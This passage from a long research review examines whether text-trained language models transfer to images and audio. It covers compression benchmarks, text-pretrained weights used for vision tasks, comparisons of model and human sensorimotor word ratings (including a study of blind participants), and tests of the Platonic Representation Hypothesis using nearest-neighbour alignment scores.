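When compression is used to send files, the model's size has to be added to the size of the compressed files, because the receiver needs the model to decompress them. The compression rate without the model is more informative about transfer. The main reason to include the weights would be to detect whether a model had stored the test files, and a model trained on text is unlikely to have stored ImageNet.

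A more serious objection is that PNG and FLAC were weak baselines here. LZMA2, a general-purpose compressor, did slightly better than PNG on the images and FLAC on the audio, probably because those formats were not designed for tiny grey patches or for 8-bit audio, to which Delétang and colleagues had reduced the original 16-bit speech. Text models did worse in later tests with stronger baselines or more realistic data.

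*LUMI* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) wrote the colour values of images as ordinary decimal numbers and gave them to the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. The model compressed a standard set of photographs to 12.60 bits per pixel, compared with 24 uncompressed and 8.95 for JPEG-XL, a modern image format. On satellite and aerial images it needed 17.40 bits per pixel, more than twice JPEG-XL's 8.03.

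*Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (Long, Novack and Donahue, 2026) repeated the method on audio with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. At 16 bits per sample, the standard for CDs, the model compressed LibriSpeech by a factor of 1.64, compared with 1.74 for FLAC, and it also did worse than FLAC on all the other 16-bit recordings. At 8 bits it beat FLAC only on spoken digits and sound effects. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier result, in which the same model clearly beat FLAC on 8-bit LibriSpeech. Part of the reason may be that the 2026 paper used 1,024-byte chunks for 8-bit audio, which gave the model half as much context.

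In all these tests, models trained on text still predicted pixels and sound well above chance, while the random data that Delétang and colleagues included as a check did not compress at all. The models seem to have picked up mostly local patterns, such as the tendency of neighbouring pixels to have similar brightness. Given the left half of each row of a photograph, the largest Chinchilla model filled in the rest with much less noise than gzip did, but the result was still incoherent. Its continuations of speech tended to fall into loops.

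### Small models trained on chosen data

Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, trained their own models on raw bytes, so they knew what the training data contained. They prepared seven training sets of 165 GB each: one of text, one of images, one of audio, and one for each equal-parts combination of these. The models were transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with at most about 20 million parameters. They tested how well the models compressed a gigabyte of each modality from sources that were not in the training data. For example, models trained on Wikipedia, books and patents were tested on Reddit posts.

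When the training data included the modality being tested, the models did very well, even counting their own size. The best one compressed LibriSpeech to 0.49 of its original size, compared with 0.54 for FLAC. The best on images reached 0.285, ahead of PNG at 0.426. The abstract also lists JPEG-XL among the formats that the models beat, but the paper's own results put JPEG-XL ahead at 0.260. (The speech ratios are much higher than those in the Chinchilla test because this audio kept its full 16 bits per sample.)

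The models did not beat the standard compressors on modalities missing from their training data. Training on 165 GB of text helped little with images or audio, and adding other modalities to the training data did not improve text compression either. A model trained on 33 GB of text alone compressed text better than one trained on 82.5 GB of text plus 82.5 GB of images or audio. Mixed training had a practical advantage, since a single model could handle all three modalities almost as well as three specialised models.

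### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The most obvious difference between the two sets of experiments is scale. The smallest Chinchilla is about 50 times the size of the largest model that Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues trained, and larger Chinchilla models did better on both images and speech. The Chinchilla models also had different training text, which included code and a wide range of web pages, and they work with tokens instead of bytes. The small models' results were penalised for model size, but this added at most 4 percentage points, so it probably explains little of the difference.

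Other evidence on scale is mixed. Long and colleagues found that the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 was seldom much better on audio than the 7-billion version, and often worse at 8 bits. Tian and colleagues found steady gains on medical images when they connected frozen text models to a trained pixel interface. Increasing the language model from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters reduced the bits per pixel from 11.58 to 9.98. However, a wider language model in their design also gets a larger interface, so some of the gain may come from the interface, which was trained on images.

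Delétang and colleagues favour a second explanation, that the models adapt within the context window. The models' weights stayed fixed, yet compression improved quickly within each chunk. This suggests that the models were learning the data's regularities as they went, much as a reader can continue the series 120, 121, 119, 120 without knowing what the numbers measure. The prompt experiment in *LUMI* supports this. Without any explanation, Llama 3.2 needed 17.73 bits per pixel on the photographs. A short instruction that every three values gave the colour of one pixel, and that the model should predict the next, cut this to 12.61. The model could evidently use what it had learned about language to interpret the numbers.

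The small models had room to adapt, since their default window of 4,096 bytes was twice what Chinchilla received, but they apparently lacked the ability to use it on unfamiliar data. Large models may acquire that ability because their training text includes many formats, such as tables, log files and program code, each with regularities that a model has to learn from context. This would fit Li and Webb's finding that more varied training data push a network towards general rules. If so, scale and adaptation are parts of one explanation, and the variety of the text matters as well. Training a small model on the whole web and a large one on a narrow collection would help to separate the effects of scale and variety.

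A less interesting possibility is that the large models' training data included images and sound encoded as text. Delétang and colleagues mention that websites might contain such data but consider it unlikely. It seems more likely than they suggest. *Faster Base64 Encoding and Decoding Using AVX2 Instructions* (2017) describes how web developers embed images, video and sound directly in pages using base64, a code that writes binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Collections of program code also contain such material. *StarCoder* (2023) reports that many files labelled as MATLAB code were data files containing large arrays of numbers, and *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes filters for removing base64 and hexadecimal data, which suggests that such data occur in collected code.

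Much of this material would have been poor preparation for the tests, though. Most images on the web are already compressed, which removes the regularities between neighbouring pixels that a model could learn. Base64 also spreads every three bytes over four characters, so the text looks nothing like the strings Chinchilla received. Plain arrays of numbers are a better match, especially for the decimal format in *LUMI*, and some may well be images or smoothly varying measurements. A clean test would train two large models on the same text, one with encoded data and one without, and compare how well they compress pixels. Until someone does that, stray data could explain part of the effect, and it is uncertain whether raw pixels were a support shift for these models or only an extreme density shift.

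### Text-trained weights as a starting point

Compression experiments test a text model without further training. Other experiments look for transfer by training the model further on images or audio and checking whether it does better than the same network trained from random weights.

Lu, Grover and colleagues popularised the idea of applying text-trained models to other kinds of data in their 2021 paper *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*. They froze most of GPT-2 and trained the rest, including the input and output layers, on tasks such as classifying images and proteins. The model did about as well as networks whose weights were all trained on the task. Rothermel and colleagues replied that year that this result depended on poorly chosen learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the weights. With better learning rates, starting from text-trained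 weights still helped, but only when the whole network was then trained on the new task.

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Language Models*, ran a similar comparison with a 110-million-parameter model that works on bytes. They pretrained copies on Wikipedia, ImageNet or LibriSpeech, and left another copy with random weights. They then trained each copy to predict the bytes of a new dataset, and finally to classify its items. Each cell below gives the bits needed per byte (lower is better), followed by classification accuracy.

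| Pretrained on | News articles | Small photographs | Spoken words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.35 / 84.7% | 3.49 / 76.7% | 1.54 / 92.4% |
| Wikipedia | 1.06 / 92.5% | 3.67 / 77.0% | 1.57 / 93.6% |
| ImageNet | 1.42 / 83.2% | 3.12 / 88.7% | 1.53 / 93.9% |
| LibriSpeech | 1.40 / 83.6% | 3.33 / 83.5% | 1.48 / 96.0% |

The model was about 5% worse at predicting the bytes of photographs when pretrained on text than when trained from scratch, and slightly worse on sound. Pretraining on images or sound also made it worse at predicting text. Transfer between images and sound was positive, and pretraining on speech raised accuracy on photographs by nearly 7 points. Wu and colleagues suggest that recordings of the physical world share byte-level patterns, whereas text is a human invention organised quite differently.

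Although text pretraining harmed prediction, it left image classification accuracy about the same and improved spoken-word classification accuracy by about a percentage point. Most of the bits in a photograph encode fine detail that hardly matters for telling a ship from a horse, so a model can get worse at predicting pixels without getting worse at recognising what they show. Compression measures prediction exactly, but it can be a poor guide to whether a model has learned anything useful for another task.

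Larger text models have given more encouraging results. *LUMI* kept Llama 3.2 frozen and trained an interface to it on a few photographs. The system needed 8.56 bits per pixel to compress new photographs, fewer than JPEG-XL, and 8.70 when the interface had trained only on medical and aerial images. The interface handles each pixel separately, so any use of earlier pixels to predict the next must happen inside the frozen language model. This does not prove that learning from text helped, because a network with random weights also mixes information from different positions, and a trained interface might be able to exploit that. Tian and colleagues compare tokenizers, parts of the interface, model sizes and amounts of training data, but a frozen random network would be a more telling control.

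Luo and Shen (2026), in *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias*, compared text-trained weights with random ones, though without freezing them. They replaced the input layer of two language models with one that accepts image patches, then trained the models to classify photographs. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories, and ImageNet here has about a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The table shows accuracy on new images.

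| Model and starting weights | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, random | 86.0% | 58.0% | 66.5% |
| GPT-2, text-trained | 87.1% | 60.4% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion), random | 79.7% | 49.3% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion), text-trained | 89.4% | 64.7% | 67.7% |

Text-trained weights helped in every comparison. The largest gain, 15.4 points for Llama on CIFAR-100, is partly due to a weak baseline. Starting from random weights, Llama did worse than the much smaller GPT-2 and had evidently memorised its training images, since it classified 99.7% of them correctly. Text-trained Llama beat randomly initialised GPT-2 by 6.7 points on CIFAR-100 and by 1.2 points on ImageNet, where GPT-2 had the advantage of training for three times as many passes through the data.

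Another of Luo and Shen's experiments suggests that the text-trained weights helped because they made the network easier to train, rather than because the models had learned something about the visual world from text. The two researchers gave the CIFAR-10 training images random labels, so a network could only memorise the label of each image. GPT-2 with text-trained weights got 93.9% of these labels right during training, while GPT-2 with random weights got 34.2%. Knowing what a horse looks like is no help with this task, so it cannot explain the difference.

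Luo and Shen turned this into a method. They first trained the network on images with random labels, which adapts it to the statistics of images without real labels, and then tested how well a simple classifier could use its representations. The first stage raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 11.5 points without text-trained weights and by 19.6 points with them. Freezing some of the language model's layers during this stage sometimes worked even better, which suggests that those layers were already useful for images.

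The text-trained weights could be doing something quite general, such as comparing items at different positions, or something even simpler. Luo and Shen observe that language models have many more extreme weights than vision models, and the spread of weight sizes alone can affect how easily a network trains. Shuffling the text-trained weights within each layer would preserve that spread but destroy any structure the model had learned. If the shuffled network did just as well on photographs, little of the benefit would come from what the model had learned from text.

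## Human ratings of sight, touch, smell and movement

Text-trained weights can help a network classify photographs of horses, but that does not show whether a text model has learned how a horse looks, sounds or smells. Psychologists study such knowledge in people through word ratings, asking, for example, how strongly they experience roses through smell. Researchers can ask a language model the same questions and compare its answers with people's.

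### The rating task

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared people with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. They report that GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on images.

The human ratings came from two surveys of English speakers. In the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words for qualities that do not directly concern a sense. Xu and colleagues used seven of these, including how pleasant, how exciting and how easy to imagine the thing is. In the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience things through actions with five parts of the body and through six senses, the usual five plus interoception (sensations inside the body, such as hunger). The comparison used 4,442 words that appear in both surveys,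 plus about 1,100 more for the Glasgow qualities.

The models received almost the same instructions as the human raters. At first they responded to the Lancaster questions with objections that they had no body, so the experimenters asked how much "human beings" experience each thing instead of how much "you" do. The task therefore tests what a model can report about human experience, not whether the model has experiences of its own.

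Xu and colleagues measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order in which two raters place the words. With n words and no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a word's two ranks. Suppose a person ranks roses highest for smell, then pasta, then noodles. A model that puts them in the same order scores 1, even if all its ratings are lower. If it swaps pasta and noodles it scores 0.5, and if it reverses the whole order it scores −1.

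### Agreement with individual people

A correlation is hard to judge without knowing how well people agree with one another. GPT-4's average ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.76 for touch and 0.64 for arousal, or how exciting something is. Two separate human surveys of arousal correlate at only 0.62, so the lower figure does not show that GPT-4 is worse at rating arousal.

Xu and colleagues therefore used agreement between individuals as the benchmark. For each quality, they correlated the ratings of many pairs of people, then correlated each model's ratings with each person's. The table counts the qualities for which they found no evidence that a model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

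| Model | Non-sensory qualities | Senses | Movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini | 3 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| PaLM | 2 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| All four | 16 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 20 |

Sample size does not explain the decline from left to right. The benchmark for the non-sensory qualities uses 22,730 pairs of people, and the one for the senses uses 105. A smaller sample makes a shortfall harder to detect, so it should have produced more matches for the senses. Differences between the participants or the rating scales may have contributed, because all the non-sensory ratings came from one survey and all the others from a second. Xu and colleagues reply that earlier work had validated both surveys, and that the models gave consistent answers when tested on other, similar surveys.

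The paper's title describes three of the models much better than it describes GPT-4. On sight, touch, and hand and arm movements, GPT-4's ratings matched people's ratings more closely than people's ratings matched each other. It fell short by less than 0.4 standard deviations on smell and on foot, mouth and torso movements. Its only large shortfall was on hearing, at 1.1 standard deviations, while PaLM fell short by more than 5 on taste.

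### Comparing whole patterns

Rating one quality at a time can miss how a word's qualities combine. Pasta and roses may both score highly for smell, but pasta is much more like noodles, because pasta and noodles also look and taste alike. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) accounts for this by comparing the distances between words.

In a made-up example, a person rates three words for smell and taste. Pasta gets 4 for smell and 5 for taste, noodles get 3 and 5, and roses get 5 and 0. If each word's two ratings are plotted as a point on a map, the distance from pasta to noodles is 1, from pasta to roses 5.1, and from noodles to roses 5.4. A model rates pasta 2 and 3, noodles 2 and 4, and roses 5 and 1, which gives distances of 1, 3.6 and 4.2. RSA computes the Spearman correlation between the two lists of distances. The correlation is 1 because both lists put the three pairs of words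 in the same order, even though five of the model's six ratings differ from the person's.

In the real ratings, each word is a point in six dimensions for the senses, five for movements and seven for the other qualities. The two OpenAI models' average correlation with people's ratings was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the non-sensory qualities, but about 0.21 lower for movements. For the two Google models, both drops were between 0.2 and 0.25. Both families were therefore weaker on movement, but the result for the senses depended heavily on the model.

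Xu and colleagues suggest that either people seldom describe movements in writing or knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. The ratings cannot distinguish between these explanations. Controlling for concreteness barely changed the pattern, which rules out the simpler explanation that the models had trouble with concrete words in general.

### Whether training on images helped

Xu and colleagues also asked whether training on images explained GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5. If it did, the improvement should be largest for qualities whose human ratings correlate strongly with those for sight. This correlation is 0.69 for ease of imagining and 0.01 for taste. Across all 18 qualities, the correlation with sight accounted for 70% of the variation in how much GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 and 26% of the variation in how much Gemini improved on PaLM.

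They call this a pilot analysis but conclude that visual input was a major factor in GPT-4's improvement. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) accept that conclusion in their commentary, *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, but ask how much sensory experience language already contains.

The inference is weak because GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than image training. It is a stronger model in general, with different training text and post-training. Some of the paper's own results also fit the explanation badly. When Xu and colleagues compared the models with individual people, taste improved most from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, with the shortfall shrinking from 2.79 standard deviations to 0.05, yet photographs convey little about taste. Gemini, which was also trained on images, did not match people on any sense. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model,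 performed comparably to GPT-4.

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026), a later study, allows a closer comparison. It had 21 models rate 751 nouns on 14 qualities, five of them sensory. The table gives the average Pearson correlation with human ratings on the five sensory qualities. Pearson correlations compare the ratings themselves instead of their order. Qwen3-VL is the vision-language counterpart of the text-only Qwen3, and the Llama 3.1 models are text-only.

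| Model | Parameters | Correlation on sensory qualities |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-VL | 4 billion | 0.19 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-VL | 8 billion | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | −0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 0.73 |

The vision-language models did worse than text-only models of the same size. Their post-training also differed, so this does not prove that images harmed them. But a larger text-only model can evidently achieve the kind of gain that Xu and colleagues attributed to images.

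The negative score for the smaller Llama model is odd, because a model with no information about the senses should score about zero, and even a small language model can generate text describing thunder as loud. The low scores may partly reflect how a model interprets the question and uses the scale. If so, some training on the task should raise them.

### Fine-tuning on human ratings

In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on the Lancaster ratings of 2,358 words and tested it on 1,572 others. Its RSA correlation with human ratings rose from 0.192 to 0.724. They trained a second copy on Dutch ratings and a third on multiple-choice questions about how things look, sound, feel, taste and smell.

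| Fine-tuned on | RSA, English words | RSA, Dutch words (senses only) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.192 | 0.125 |
| English ratings | 0.724 | 0.641 |
| Dutch ratings | 0.577 | 0.721 |

Most of the improvement carried over between the languages, and it also carried over from the senses to movement. The Dutch ratings covered only the six senses, but training on them raised the RSA correlation for movements from 0.105 to 0.345. Training on the multiple-choice questions helped much less, raising that correlation only to 0.140, and the model rated words no better than before on 5 of the 11 individual senses and movements.

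Wu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reorganised the model's representations to be more human-like. They point out that the fine-tuned model did best on different words from the original, so the training did more than improve performance equally on every word. But they measured only the model's answers, which could have changed because the model learned something about the senses or because it learned how people answer this kind of question.

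The second explanation seems more likely to account for most of the gain. The training ratings contained no facts about the 1,572 test words. If the model learns that people give "violin" a high score for hearing, it can infer a high score for "cello" only if it already treats the two as similar. Its knowledge of cellos must therefore have come from earlier training.

Learning to use the scale could mean learning to spread answers out instead of giving many words the same score, or learning what people count as experiencing something by sight. Someone rating a wedding, for example, has to decide how much of the experience is visual and how much is emotional. Learning the scale must involve more than giving every word a higher or lower score, since that would leave the order of the words unchanged and could not improve a rank correlation.

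The failure of the multiple-choice training fits this explanation, because the questions contain sensory facts but no ratings. However, it used only 800 questions, compared with 25,938 English ratings and 14,148 Dutch ones, so it may have failed for lack of data. A more informative test would be to train a model on ratings and see whether it gets better at ordinary questions about how things look and feel, as it should if rating words teaches it about the senses.

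Wu and colleagues present fine-tuning as a less resource-intensive alternative to training on images, but their experiment cannot support this because the model they fine-tuned, GPT-4o-mini, had already been trained on images. Before fine-tuning, its visual ratings had a correlation of −0.08 with human ratings, which is further evidence that training on images does not by itself produce human-like ratings.

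Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026) ran a similar test in *Words that make SENSE*, training a very small network to predict the Lancaster ratings from fixed lists of numbers that older language programs had assigned to words using text alone. With ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average squared error on new words was 0.016, compared with 0.028 for always guessing the average. The lists therefore contained a good part of the information in the ratings, and the network learned from the human ratings how to extract it.

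Errors were smallest for taste and smell, which Gupta and colleagues take as a sign that text captures these senses well. But most words are rated close to zero for both senses, as Wu and colleagues show, so even a poor predictor would make small errors. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, taste had the lowest correlation after fine-tuning, at 0.56.

### Descriptions without a named quality

A rating question specifies which quality to consider. Chlapanis and colleagues also tested what models mention without that guidance. They asked the 21 models for four properties or situations associated with each of 293 abstract nouns. For "art", a person might mention a painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe.

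Another language model sorted the answers into four categories: senses and movement, emotions and inner states, social matters, and verbal associations. For each word, Chlapanis and colleagues then compared the share of answers in each category with the shares from people's answers in an earlier experiment. The highest average correlation was 0.37, for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. GPT-5.4 scored 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.26. Larger models were not reliably better. The models resembled one another more than they resembled people, and they gave more verbal associations and fewer emotions than people did. A second experiment with different words and categories gave similar results.

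The same models did far better on the rating task. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached an average correlation of 0.76 over all 14 qualities. The paper gives two figures for the highest correlation one could expect: 0.89 in the main text and 0.78 in the appendix that explains the calculation. Depending on which is right, the model either falls somewhat short of people or almost matches them. Scores for movement were again low, at 0.12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.39 for Claude Opus 4.6, though they are based on a single quality.

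Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can recognise sensory, emotional and social qualities when asked about them, but do not use them unprompted as people do. They found some support for this inside two small Gemma models, where certain patterns of activity tracked the human ratings. When they strengthened the pattern most closely tied to social content, the share of social answers rose by 14.7 percentage points.

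The gap in spontaneous answers is probably real, but its size is partly due to how the comparison was made. The human ceiling of 0.97 is the correlation expected between two groups of people, whose individual quirks average out. Ten runs of one model are more like one person answering ten times. The proper benchmark would be the correlation between a single person's answers and the group's average, which would also be lower than 0.97. The people in the first experiment also responded to German words, while the models responded to English translations.

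Chlapanis and colleagues' results for concrete words do not fully support their description of the gap as specific to abstract concepts. Correlations were higher for concrete words, between 0.29 and 0.53, but still well below the agreement among people, which was above 0.9. Machine sorting does not seem to explain the low correlations, since sorting three models' answers by hand changed the average correlation by only about 0.01.

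### Concepts in models trained only to predict text

Post-training complicates all these comparisons because it uses human feedback. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, avoided this problem by using base models, which have only been pretrained. They also examined the models' internal representations instead of asking for ratings.

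The experimenters gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 a series of descriptions, each followed by the word it described, and then a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite". With 24 examples, the model produced the exact word 89% of the time. They used the model's internal representation just before it answered as its representation of the concept.

They used these representations to estimate how people rate things within a category, such as the speed of different animals. Across 52 combinations of category and quality, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.817. They also used the representations to sort objects into everyday categories, such as animals and food, with 91% accuracy.

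The model did less well on a task in which people had looked at pictures of three objects and chosen the odd one out. Its representations predicted 52% of the choices. Guessing would get 33%, and disagreement between people limits the best possible score to about 68%. The model made the most errors when people had relied on colour or texture. Xu, Zhang and colleagues also tried to reconstruct a map of human similarity judgements from the model's representations, and found the largest gaps in colour, followed by texture and shape. This fits Browning and LeCun's argument that language keeps relations but loses visual detail.

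### Colour and sight in people born blind

People born blind also learn about appearance. *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) found that they were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. But they agreed with sighted people that two bananas or two stop signs are more likely to share a colour than two cars are, and they gave similar reasons. They also made similar judgements about invented objects. These findings are nearly the reverse of a common intuition, which a National Eye Institute summary (2021) traces to the philosopher John Locke, that a blind person could memorise that marigolds are yellow but would miss any deeper understanding of colour.

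Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan note in *Learning about color from language* (2025) that many people born blind also connect red with heat and blue with cold, as sighted people do. The same researchers found such associations in the statistics of written language. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from an early age judged red to be heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people did.

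*Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (Speed, Poort and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest human parallel to the model experiments. In the study, 17 people who had been blind from birth or early childhood and 17 sighted people rated 100 Dutch nouns on the six senses. Like the models, the participants had to say how people in general experience each thing. The average rating for sight was 4.09 out of 5 in the blind group and 4.36 in the sighted group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

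Blind and sighted participants gave similar ratings on average but disagreed about particular words, especially for sight. The Spearman correlation between the two groups' ratings was 0.94 for smell and 0.93 for touch, but only 0.55 for sight. Blind participants rated perfume as much less visual than sighted participants did, perhaps because they knew less about the design of the bottles, and they rated kerosene as more visual. The figure of 0.55 is rough because each group had only 17 people and the list contained mostly visible objects. The low correlation still suggests that a model's imperfect ratings of sight do not prove that it lacks concepts, since nobody would conclude that the blind participants lack them.

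Two differences between language models and blind people limit the comparison. A language model trains on so much text that it is much less likely than a blind person to miss a common fact such as the colour of bananas. But blind people can touch, hear and move around the objects they talk about. Speed and colleagues' blind participants gave higher ratings for touch than the sighted group (3.35 compared with 2.74), except for animals, most of which people rarely handle. If touch helps to compensate for the lack of sight, blind people's knowledge of appearance shows that a person can do without one sense, which is weaker evidence about a model that has none.

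## Whether text models and image models come to represent things alike

In rating studies, researchers test a text model's answers to questions about the senses. They can also directly compare the model's internal representations with those of a model trained only on images. If both models encode huskies much like wolves and quite unlike buses, the text must have conveyed some of what the photographs show.

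### The hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that neural networks are converging on one way of representing the world, regardless of their architecture or the modality they train on. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. On this view, photographs and sentences are different shadows of the same events, and a good enough model of either also models the events. Sutskever similarly described text as a projection of the world.

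"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons why larger and more broadly trained models should come to represent things alike. A representation that serves a thousand tasks has to meet more conditions than one that serves ten, so fewer representations qualify. If one of them is best, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, so two large networks that could fit their data in many ways will probably settle on similar ones.

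All of this could be true of image models among themselves and of text models among themselves. To explain why the two groups should also converge on each other, Huh and colleagues analyse an idealised world made of separate events. A network in this world learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together or came from random moments. After perfect training, the similarity between its representations of observations a and b equals, apart from a constant,

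PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))].

This quantity, the pointwise mutual information (PMI), measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. Suppose forks and knives each appear in 10% of moments and appear together in 5%. By chance, they would appear together in only 1%, so their PMI is log 5, or about 1.6. If every event has exactly one picture and one word, the words "fork" and "knife" occur together as often as their pictures do. A network trained on the words therefore arrives at the same PMI as one trained on the pictures, for this pair and every other.

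Text and images lead to roughly similar representations of colour. Huh and colleagues estimated how similar colours are from which ones occur together in small photographs, and compared the result with language models' representations of colour words. Both were close to how people perceive colours.

Huh and colleagues concede that real sentences and pictures do not match one to one. Their examples are a total solar eclipse, which no description fully conveys, and the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which no picture fully conveys. They expect the information two modalities share to limit how similar their representations can become, but leave open whether this limit matters in practice. The harbour town whose lighthouse could stand on either pier illustrates the limit, because the same text describes two different towns.

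### Counting shared neighbours

Two models may use different numbers of dimensions and arrange them differently, so comparing their raw numbers is pointless. Huh and colleagues compare neighbours instead. They give a vision model a set of pictures and a language model the captions of those pictures. For each item they list the k items that each model represents most similarly, and count how many appear on both lists. With n items, the mutual nearest-neighbour score is

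score = (1/n) × Σ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k,

where A(i) and B(i) are the two lists for item i. It runs from 0, when no neighbours match, to 1, when all do.

Here is a made-up collection of six items with k = 1.

| Item | Nearest picture | Nearest caption | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | Wolf | Poodle | 0 |
| Wolf | Husky | Husky | 1 |
| Poodle | Husky | Husky | 1 |
| Taxi | Private car | Bus | 0 |
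| Private car | Taxi | Taxi | 1 |
| Bus | Taxi | Taxi | 1 |

A husky looks like a wolf, but writers mention it alongside other dogs. A taxi looks like a private car, but writers often mention it alongside buses. With k = 1, the score is 4/6, or 0.67. With k = 2, each item's list contains the other two animals or the other two vehicles, and the score rises to 1. The models agree completely about the two groups but only partly about the order within them, so k determines how much detail the score measures.

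Unrelated models also share some neighbours by chance. One model's list contains k of the n − 1 other items, so each entry on the other model's list matches with probability k/(n − 1). This is also the expected score, which is close to k/n in a large collection. In the example, the score expected by chance is 0.2 for k = 1 and 0.4 for k = 2.

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia to measure what fraction of an item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in a language model and a vision model. Chance alone would produce a score of about 0.01. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with vision models, but the best score was only 0.16, or 1.6 neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the rest is noise or real disagreement.

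### Scores that grow with model size

Larger models might score higher on measures of similarity for reasons unrelated to what they learned. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that a network's width and depth can both inflate these measures.

Width matters most for measures that use all the similarities in a collection at once, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA). When there are few items and each representation has many dimensions, even unrelated representations get a positive CKA score, and the score rises with the number of dimensions. In the Wikipedia test, the widest models had eight times as many dimensions as there were items. Depth matters because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. A deeper model has more layers to compare, so its best match is more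 likely to be high by chance.

The correction is to shuffle the captions, so that each picture has a random partner, and repeat the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best layers. Let τ be the threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the observed score is below τ. An observed score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.125, and a perfect score stays at 1.

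Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them, and propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis limited to neighbours.

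A correlation of 0.45 still supports convergence, but more weakly. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that the calibrated CKA trend is still in the same direction when one compares middle layers or last layers, but leaves open whether the overall arrangement converges. The neighbour result holds after the correction, so it is the better test case, although it depends heavily on what counts as a neighbour.

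### Larger collections

In a collection of 1,024 varied pictures, the nearest neighbour of a photo of a car may be a photo of any other vehicle, because the collection has nothing closer. Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million captioned images and looked up the neighbours of the original 1,024. They compared DINOv2, a vision model that Meta trained on images without captions, with OpenLLaMA, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters.

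As the collection grew, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with ten neighbours and from 0.058 to 0.001 with one. It stayed about the same when the neighbourhood was always a hundredth of the collection. At the largest size, a hundredth is 150,000 neighbours, which is enough to test whether models separate vehicles from animals but hardly whether they separate one car from another. Ten out of 1,024 is also about a hundredth, so the original test measured coarse agreement too. The same applies to the neighbours in Gröger and colleagues' hypothesis.

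The score of 0.008 is far above chance, which is 0.0000007 in a collection of 15 million, and Koepke and colleagues accept that the models share something. But identical representations would agree at every level of detail, and these share fewer than one neighbour in a hundred.

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether larger collections make the test harder for any two models, by comparing models of the same modality in collections of up to a million items. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA agreed on the nearest neighbour about 60% of the time at every collection size, and two versions of DINOv2 agreed between 35% and 45% of the time. Models of one modality can evidently agree on fine distinctions, so the collapse in agreement between text and image models needs another explanation.

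Koepke and colleagues tested whether poor captions might explain why scores fell as the collection grew, since Wikipedia's captions are short and often name a place or person without describing the picture. They had a Gemini model write descriptions of around 500 words for a million images. Scores rose overall but still fell as the collection grew. In a separate test on ImageNet photographs, longer descriptions stopped helping somewhere between 100 and 250 words.

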